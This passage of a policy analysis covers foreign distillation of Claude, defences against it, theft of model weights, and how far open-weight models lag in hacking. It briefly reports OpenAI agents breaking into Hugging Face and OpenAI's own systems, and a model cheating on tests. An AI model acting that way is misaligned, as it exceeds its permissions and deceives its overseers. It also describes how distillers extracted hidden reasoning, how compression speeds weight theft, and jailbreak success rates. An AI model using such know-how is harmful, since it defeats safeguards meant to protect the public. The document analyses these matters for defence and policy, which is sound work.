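| GPT's reasoning | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Compared with training on questions and answers alone, adding the reasoning helped the small model enormously on school problems and by one to five percentage points on competition problems. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full version. The small model was tiny and started from almost nothing, so these figures are a poor guide to how much Alibaba or Moonshot could improve a large model that already reasons well.

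A lab can also use the stronger model to grade answers. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, which let DeepSeek's own model learn from the scores by trial and error.

The copy tends to lose the original's safeguards because it learns only from the collected answers. Millions of answers about programming and logic include few refusals, so the copy learns to program and reason but learns little about refusing. The classifiers and the investigators who ban accounts stay with the original provider. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites two earlier studies for the claim that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either subject.

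In a cable quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, the State Department accuses the copiers of deliberately removing security protocols, though ordinary distillation can have the same effect without any deliberate effort. The department also concedes that the copies may match the original on selected tests but not in full performance.

A new developer can add its own safeguards or other restrictions. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects.

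### From three laboratories to seven

In its first published counts, on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it named seven laboratories, and most of the counts were much larger.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
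| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

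The September counts cover different lengths of time, so they aren't a fair way to rank the laboratories. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. Better detection may explain some of the growth since February. Some exchanges were requests that Chinese companies forwarded to Claude on behalf of their customers, so an exchange is not necessarily training data.

According to the September report, Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but Moonshot passed some of their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some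 of them outside military facilities.

Anthropic refuses to serve the Chinese military, but this user reached Claude without trying to. Anthropic's account does not include Claude's answer, so it is unclear whether the request helped anyone watch the person. DeepSeek forwarded similar material, including work by engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. It also forwarded requests from someone handling data for an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and those requests exposed working passwords for a Russian government database to an American company. A security service that uses a cheap commercial model risks the same kind of exposure.

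Anthropic has high confidence in its attributions. In February it relied on IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

The American government backed the general accusation on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies. Five were also on Anthropic's September list, and the sixth was StepFun. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

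The advisory widens the accusation beyond Claude, but it contains little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of its details are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean a later version of V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3. Moonshot could have added such data late in training if it worked fast.

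### Defences and the October results

The sign of distillation is tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Each request looks normal on its own, because it may only ask the model to analyse data and explain its reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks across accounts for shared payment methods, matching patterns and coordinated timing, then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation and ban them together. It also requires proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country.

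Much of the recent work against distillation protects Claude's reasoning. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning and keeps the full text encrypted. Distillers then looked for prompts that would make it reveal the full text. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

Anthropic has since made this kind of trial and error harder. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that, on two of the newest models, API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation. Older models with weaker protections can't read reasoning that newer ones produced. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. Anthropic sometimes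 bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a version of this in which the stronger model first reasons properly, then rewrites its reasoning so that a student model trained on it learns less. Two student models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did worse after training on the rewritten text. Telling the stronger model to write unhelpful reasoning in one step had little effect, and students stayed within 3% of their normal accuracy.

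Altered answers could waste a copier's time and money, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying might never know why the answers had become worse. A customer who gets a refusal at least knows that something is wrong. The agencies warn that Chinese companies already test the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

Anthropic already shares its findings with other companies and the authorities. Distillers spread their work over several providers, so the agencies also want AI companies and legitimate resellers to compare activity across their platforms. Anthropic and OpenAI might then both flag a laboratory that moves from Claude to GPT.

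The first results look good. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this means 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, and that Anthropic puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%.

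Anthropic calls this early evidence, and nobody independent has audited it. The company measured extraction on its own platform and can count only what it detects. A distiller who moved to another provider would also look like a success. The measure covers reasoning, so a laboratory could still collect ordinary answers and summaries, which are less useful for training a student model but still help.

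The range from 90 to 99% is also wide. For Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million and a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories in February. Anthropic says distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories harvested, so a 90% cut might not be enough.

The false alarms seem tolerable by comparison. At a rate below 0.1%, most customers would never notice them, but a customer charged for a wrongly blocked request could fairly complain.

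Anthropic admits that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt to beat the new defences. It plans to add the classifier to every future model strong enough to attract distillers. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, it has turned away trillions of tokens' worth of business and thinks other developers and cloud platforms must act too. One company's defences aren't enough, since Zhipu gave up on Fable 5 and moved to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen distillation attempts on every Claude model except Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which it does not sell to the general public.

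### How much of China's progress is copied?

The American agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". In February, Anthropic made the more modest claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A laboratory that has no training process for a particular skill can catch up much faster by collecting a little data from the leader in that skill. But in most distillation, developers use another model to clean up and refine data they already have, which several models could do.

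The number of exchanges doesn't show how much Claude contributed to Alibaba's Qwen. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the two, which Alibaba could do but Anthropic and the American government can't. Chinese laboratories also need their own chips, data and engineers to turn the answers into a strong model. Anthropic itself argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The published evidence better supports calling the answers' contribution "significant" than calling it "core".

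These laboratories also got help beyond distillation. Alibaba used Claude to build its internal systems for developing models, and Zhipu used it to write training tasks and check data. Both used Claude more as an engineer than as a model to copy. Banning the accounts would stop this kind of use, but slowing the extraction of Claude's reasoning wouldn't.

### China's denial and the companies' motives

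The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In April, after a White House official accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI technology on an industrial scale, the foreign ministry called the accusations "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from July, responds to the claim that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Georgetown University researchers who translated the statement point out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled any American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

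The ministry responded similarly to the September advisory, calling distillation "a common practice", accusing the United States of "anxiety and double standards" and threatening countermeasures, as KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. Distillation is common, as American companies also say, but they usually distil their own models or have permission. The ministry's response doesn't answer the charge that companies used fake identities and stolen credit cards to distil someone else's model.

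The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss. American developers trained their models on huge collections of other people's writing, often without asking, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Anthropic now objects when competitors train their models on Claude's answers, even though it trained Claude on the work of authors who objected. Opening thousands of fraudulent accounts is different from reading published text, but the difference may not matter much to a novelist whose book Anthropic took from a pirate library. Fortune (2026) treats the line between theft and standard industry practice as disputed.

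The companies also gain commercially if governments treat distillation as a threat to national security, because measures against it also protect them from cheaper competitors. China's commerce ministry calls the crackdown a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai expect the United States to use the issue to justify further export controls and sanctions. Anthropic supports controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

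Anthropic's selfish motive is a good reason to want outsiders to check the counts and the size of the effect, but it has little bearing on whether Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's claims about specific accounts and dates are therefore more convincing than its broader claims about national security.

### From a company's copy to a government's use

Alibaba and Moonshot are businesses, and a business may copy a rival just to sell a better chatbot. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories "can" pass copied abilities to armies, spies and police. Showing that they have done so would require evidence that a government uses the models and that the copied abilities affect what it does with them.

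There is good evidence that Chinese authorities use such models. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cites a Georgetown study of more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. The study found that the military was trying to use AI, including DeepSeek's models, for command, surveillance and targeting. He also cites an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation report that found DeepSeek's models in military and police settings. The user with the Chengdu camera data fits the same pattern, as do the police engineers whose requests DeepSeek forwarded.

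The effect of copying is much less clear. Most of the counted exchanges took place in 2026, after the military wrote those requests and Jamestown published its report. A police force may also want DeepSeek's model because it is cheap, Chinese and good enough to summarise files, and all of that might have been true without copying from Claude.

Copying is most likely to matter in hacking, where a small gain in skill can open a network that was previously safe. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted hacking abilities from leading American models while it developed GLM-5.3. An American government testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, and found that it could build complete exploits. Any state can download it, including many that could never have run a distillation campaign. It is unknown how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from the American models.

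A Chinese intelligence service can therefore wait for a Chinese laboratory to copy Claude and release its next model, rather than copying Claude itself. The service will get that model later than an American customer gets the original, and the copy may be weaker. To lengthen the delay, an American company should concentrate its ownership checks on AI developers and resellers.

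## Whether a company can protect its weights from a state

A state that doesn't want to wait for a weaker copy can try to steal the original model's weights. Country bans, classifiers, account closures and vetting work only while the company runs the model, so a successful theft defeats them all.

Stealing a model also saves the thief most of its cost. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND cite estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. They put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

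People who disagree about who should use closed models mostly agree that companies must guard the weights. Refusing Chinese-owned customers achieves little if Chinese intelligence has its own copy, and a contract can't restrain a ministry that has stolen the model. Advocates of openness also have a reason to oppose theft, since it secretly gives the model to one government and not to its opponents. Guarding the weights is pointless only if the developer has already published them.

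### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which companies and governments now use as a common scale. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

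| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login checks with a second factor, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
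| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight layers |

The wording is more cautious for the top two levels. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks in its row, while one at SL5 can only "plausibly" claim to. The experts also disagreed most about these two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The levels are informed judgements about what should work, so a company that takes every measure on the SL4 list can't be sure of stopping SL4 attackers.

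RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company can't easily defend against a method it has never heard of, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Agencies that know about those attacks can warn the company, and they also have long experience running secret facilities.

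Some of the work will take years even with that help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that companies could make some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take much longer.

### The main defences

The simplest protection is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A company can reduce the conflict between security and research by giving researchers software that lets them run experiments on a model but not copy it.

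The company can require a second person's approval for the few employees who need more access. Anthropic (2026) describes a planned control that would give employees temporary access only if they justify it, confirm it with a physical security device and have a colleague approve it. A spy would then have to recruit both employees, or recruit one and deceive the other. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait, since anyone who opens them is probably an intruder.

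Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. According to METR, Amazon now claims that the machines it uses for AI have confidential computing properties. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes going further with hardware built specifically to protect weights.

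Companies also need to vet staff, look for signs that someone is under pressure, and guard their buildings. At SL4, RAND adds occasional integrity tests for employees and checks on investors, who could use their influence to gain access. Checks on staff can be unfair if a company treats foreign birth as a warning sign, and they may drive away researchers it needs.

Strong protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if someone leaves an unprotected copy on a test server.

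### How long would copying take?

Weights are large files, so a company can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the limit is one gigabyte a day. Copying them all would take 1,000 days, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

The delay also gives the company time to notice the copying. If investigators had a 1% chance of detecting it each day, the thief would have almost no chance of going undetected for 1,000 days (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004).

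However, the figure of 1,000 days assumes that the thief copies the full file through the limited connection. Compression can shorten the time, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). A file a quarter of the size would take 250 days to copy, and the thief's chance of going unnoticed would rise to about 8%. An insider might be able to raise the limit or find a copy that the limit doesn't cover. Someone who steals the hardware doesn't need the connection, although encryption may protect the weights.

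A public service also has to send out far more than a gigabyte a day. If an average answer takes four kilobytes, one gigabyte covers only 250,000 answers. A provider that sends 100 million answers a day needs 400 gigabytes, enough to carry a terabyte in two and a half days. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so fiercely over output limits, which suit storage and research machines much better than the servers that answer customers.

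For those servers, the company can check that outgoing data are the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such a check, meant to make covertly copying the weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anthropic is working on similar checks and now attaches digital signatures to all model traffic inside its systems. So far these measures have caught one harmless error, which shows that they can detect a rare fault but not that they would catch a skilled thief.

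### What companies promise

The following table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and, for the other four companies, the policies that METR compared in December 2025.

| Company | Promise | Attackers outside the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To keep or improve the protections it adopted in May 2025 | Targeted state attacks with new methods, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state |
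| OpenAI | Six kinds of security practice for models at its "High" capability level | No attackers named |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research | States, and at SL2 also insiders and organised criminals |
| Meta | For the riskiest models, access for a few experts and protection as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" | No attackers named |
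| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker | States |

None of the five clearly promises to stop a determined state. Google DeepMind's use of SL2 is especially hard to justify, because a foreign intelligence service would want a model that could seriously help with cyberattacks. RAND's description of SL2 leaves out insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. Google DeepMind does recommend SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but only if the whole field adopts it.

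Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect its weights in May 2025. Its policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it promised to stop, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone working for a state. The company released Claude Opus 4 under new protections the same month. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections, which include limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. They are useful, but the policy still excludes sophisticated insiders, the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

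Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in making new biological weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that recommendation alone. Its own plan includes research on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it aims to complete most of a list of other security improvements by July 2027.

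OpenAI's rules fell behind its models. Its 2025 framework did not specify security measures for models at the "Critical" level, and the company expected to add them before it built such a model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, an upcoming model. Less than two weeks later, it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

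Outsiders can compare these promises more easily than they can check the security behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that protection varies across the industry and may not stop sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for independent tests by expert attackers, with the results planned to go to the company's management. Publishing every weakness would help thieves, so a sensible compromise would be for an independent tester to publish only the security level a company reached.

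### Known leaks and intrusions

According to the International AI Safety Report, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that most sophisticated intruders stay hidden for years, and a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

RAND counts at least one leak of model weights, and arguably two, involving models from Meta and Mistral. Before the leaks, Meta had given its weights to outside researchers, and Mistral had given its weights to an early customer. A company that installs a model on a foreign ministry's network takes a similar risk.

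Other break-ins, including one into Microsoft's email systems, involved no known theft of weights. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets usually include passwords and access keys. No state was behind the attack, but a company now has to treat its own models, as well as its staff, as possible insider threats. A spy who could get instructions to such an agent might not need to recruit an employee.

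### Work towards SL5

The Security Level 5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into something companies can build. Its more than 50 participants include AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). In May 2025 its co-leader set a goal of making SL5 available to American laboratories within three years (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). The group published its standard a year later (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*).

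The American government has begun to help. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. It also held a workshop whose agenda included presentations on the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

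A written standard gives engineers a common target, but someone still has to design the hardware and construct the buildings. The task force's three-year goal runs to 2028, so companies will probably train several more generations of models before SL5 is available.

### The cost to research

Tighter security slows research. Engineers may have to wait for approval before running an experiment, use tools that hide the weights from them, or work in a room without their phones. Limits on outgoing data also make it harder to train one model across several data centres, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data. At SL5, RAND expects a company to leave a fault unrepaired if fixing it would mean connecting an outside device to the isolated network.

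Ordinary security tools may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and shutting down machines after a suspected break-in wastes expensive computing time, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. A manager choosing between finishing a training run and investigating an odd signal may be tempted to finish the run. The shortage of chips creates similar pressure before a data centre opens. A Lava Labs analysis reported by SecurityWeek found that operators often accept less suitable processors with weaker isolation.

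A state might also steal research methods. A later RAND report explains that these are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A state that learned how a company trained its model would still need chips and data, but it could avoid many expensive mistakes. Stopping such leaks would require limiting what researchers tell each other, which could damage the research more than restricting access to one large file of weights would.

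### Data centres abroad

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state steals weights secretly. RAND warns that companies would find it much harder to protect their weights where intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. An American company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi faces a similar problem, because the host government controls the police, the electricity supply and entry to the country, and could send soldiers to take the machines.

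Confidential computing would help if the company kept the encryption keys in its home country and the hardware resisted someone with physical possession of it. But a state could take the machines to a laboratory and work on them for months, and RAND lists breaking through hardware protection among its attacks. The company also has to trust local staff, contractors and suppliers.

A local partner's promise offers little protection against its own government. G42, the Emirati group building OpenAI's cluster, has a policy whose highest level requires security strong enough to resist state-backed attempts to steal weights. That could help against Iranian spies, but Emirati authorities could order G42 to cooperate with them, just as Anthropic fears Beijing could order a Chinese firm to do.

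The safest arrangement is for a company to keep its strongest model's weights in its home country and serve foreign customers over the network. This slows the service a little and sends customers' data abroad, which many governments want to avoid. The company could run a less dangerous model in the customer's country for sensitive government records and reserve the strongest one for work that can leave the country. Weights kept at home still need strong physical security. Anthropic added physical protection of data centres to its published goals in October 2026, as it expanded its own construction.

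### Should training wait for security?

Holding back a model's release doesn't prevent theft, because the weights exist as soon as training begins. Some people therefore argue that a company shouldn't train a very dangerous model until it can protect the weights. OpenAI has shown that a company can delay training for safety reasons: in August 2026 it paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it tightened network access and permissions. It was worried mainly about models escaping, but some of the same controls also make it harder for spies to break in.

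The usual reply is that rivals will not wait. Anthropic once promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but has since weakened that promise. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the more responsible company will lose its ability to do safety research.

That reply is less convincing about theft than about other risks. If the rival is a foreign state, a company that trains a stronger model without protecting it may be developing it for that state. *AI Security Priorities* warns that the theft of weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and intensify the race.

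Waiting for SL5 before training anything stronger would probably mean stopping until 2028 or later, and no leading company is likely to do that alone. A more realistic rule would match security to the model's expected capabilities. It could require SL3 before training a model that would seriously help with cyberattacks, and SL4 before training one that could automate AI research. The SL4 requirement would still mean a real delay for a company that hasn't reached that level, so such a company should start the slow work on hardware and buildings well before it plans the training run.

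## Whether one company's restraint matters when other models are available

A foreign government doesn't need to steal an American company's weights if it can download a Chinese model that is good enough for its purpose. The effect of a company's restraint therefore depends on what the government could do with that company's model that it couldn't do with the next best one. If it could do the same things with either, refusing keeps the company out of the misuse but doesn't protect anyone.

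Suppose a spy agency could break into 20 ministries with the best model but only 12 with the next best (the numbers are invented). Refusing the agency access to the best model protects eight ministries at first. If the next best model catches up six months later, and three of the eight have fixed their networks by then, the refusal has prevented three break-ins and delayed five. The other 12 break-ins may have taken the agency more work, because a weaker model needs more attempts and more supervision. But if a rival company supplies an equally good model, the refusal has only moved the misuse to that company's model.

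When one company refuses a government, the next best model is often another company's closed model. OpenAI and Google have sold to Chinese-owned firms that Anthropic refuses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Claude Mythos 5 in a British test of simulated network attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If every closed provider refuses, the government can still use open-weight models. Together, the closed providers can therefore deny it, at most, roughly the difference in capability between their models and open ones. One company acting alone usually achieves less.

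### Testing Kimi K3

In July 2026, British and American government testers measured that gap for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The test measures how far a model gets, from crashing the program to running an attacker's own code, which is the worst outcome for the victim. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the previous best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never ran its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average.

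In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of such tests.

A patient attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate of about £65 for one full attempt at a realistic simulated attack, so 22 would cost around £1,400. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real victim might notice an early attempt and block the rest, especially since current models tend to attack noisily. Repetition also helps less with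 tasks like the V8 exploits, where Kimi K3 never succeeded.

The test ran the closed models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. With those safeguards in place, a spy with an ordinary account might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model with good filters. The gap in the test better reflects what a spy would gain by stealing a closed model's weights, entering a vetting programme fraudulently or finding a serious jailbreak.

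### Testing GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the American testing centre later judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

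Anthropic's researchers got complete exploits from GLM-5.3 in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). By late August, anyone who could run GLM-5.3 had access to that level of ability despite Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview.

Closed models had improved by then. About 12% of GLM-5.3's attempts produced a complete exploit, compared with about 49% for the best closed models in the July test. This comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different settings, but closed models also led in other results. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Baptista and Chen. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once and refused none,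 according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Leading closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

The gap is much smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in code, Zhipu reports scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. Nobody has independently verified those scores. But two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had already found GLM-5.2 comparable to leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

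Some of this skill may come from remembering code seen in training. Irregular reviewed GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find flaws planted in open-source code, and found that remembered code had contributed to roughly 80% of those successes. It had also seen closed models use remembered code this way. Such memory would not help an agency search a ministry's private software.

### How many months behind?

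Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones overall. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, reached a similar figure by comparing models with human experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, gives a later estimate that covers GLM-5.3.

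| Source | What the models had to do | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 separate hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | About 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks, measured against the time human experts need | About 5.7 months |
| Barry | Several cyber tests combined in one index | 6 to 7 months |

The later figure is higher than most of the others, but the methods differ too much to conclude that the lag is growing. AISI's seven-month figure rests on fewer scenarios than its four-month one, so AISI considers it weaker evidence. AISI also thinks its tests may slightly understate the capabilities of open models, because it did not tune them for the tasks. An intelligence service could tune them. Distillation may help keep the lag short, so better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag.

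Lyptus estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model that is 5.7 months behind can handle tasks about half as long. When the best closed models could complete tasks that take an expert three hours, the best open ones could presumably complete tasks that take about an hour and a half.

### What a few months give defenders

Delaying attackers' access to a model protects people only if defenders use the time to find and fix flaws. Many security researchers give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Suppose the developer needs all 90. If attackers get a similar model after four months, or about 120 days, the fix arrives in time only for flaws that defenders find in the first 30 days. If attackers get one after seven months, defenders have about 120 days to search, four times as long. Users also need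 time to install the fixes, which shortens both search periods.

There are far more flaws than developers can fix in a few months. By October, six months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and its partners had found about 134,500 flaws, and developers had announced roughly 9,300 fixes. At that pace of about 1,550 fixes a month, the rest would take nearly seven years. Fixing only the 33,000 or so that testers had rated high or critical would take up to 21 months. These estimates are too pessimistic, since the count misses unannounced fixes and many of the reports were new. Still, a six-month lead is enough time for only a small share of the work, so defenders should use it to fix the worst flaws in the most widely used software.

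Zhipu also has a backlog of unpublished flaws. It says its systems found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and only 53 of those flaws were public when it announced GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Chinese authorities could demand details of the rest while developers are still working on fixes.

Security fixes can also help attackers. An open-source developer may publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the correction can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Restraint by Anthropic or OpenAI can't protect Firefox users from this, because GLM-5.3 is already public. Mozilla could protect them by shipping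 its fixes sooner after publishing the code.

In October 2026 developers disclosed so many critical flaws that people called the month "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks this "seems like the system working", with more people joining the effort to repair the internet. If he is right, defenders now need more people at least as much as they need more time.

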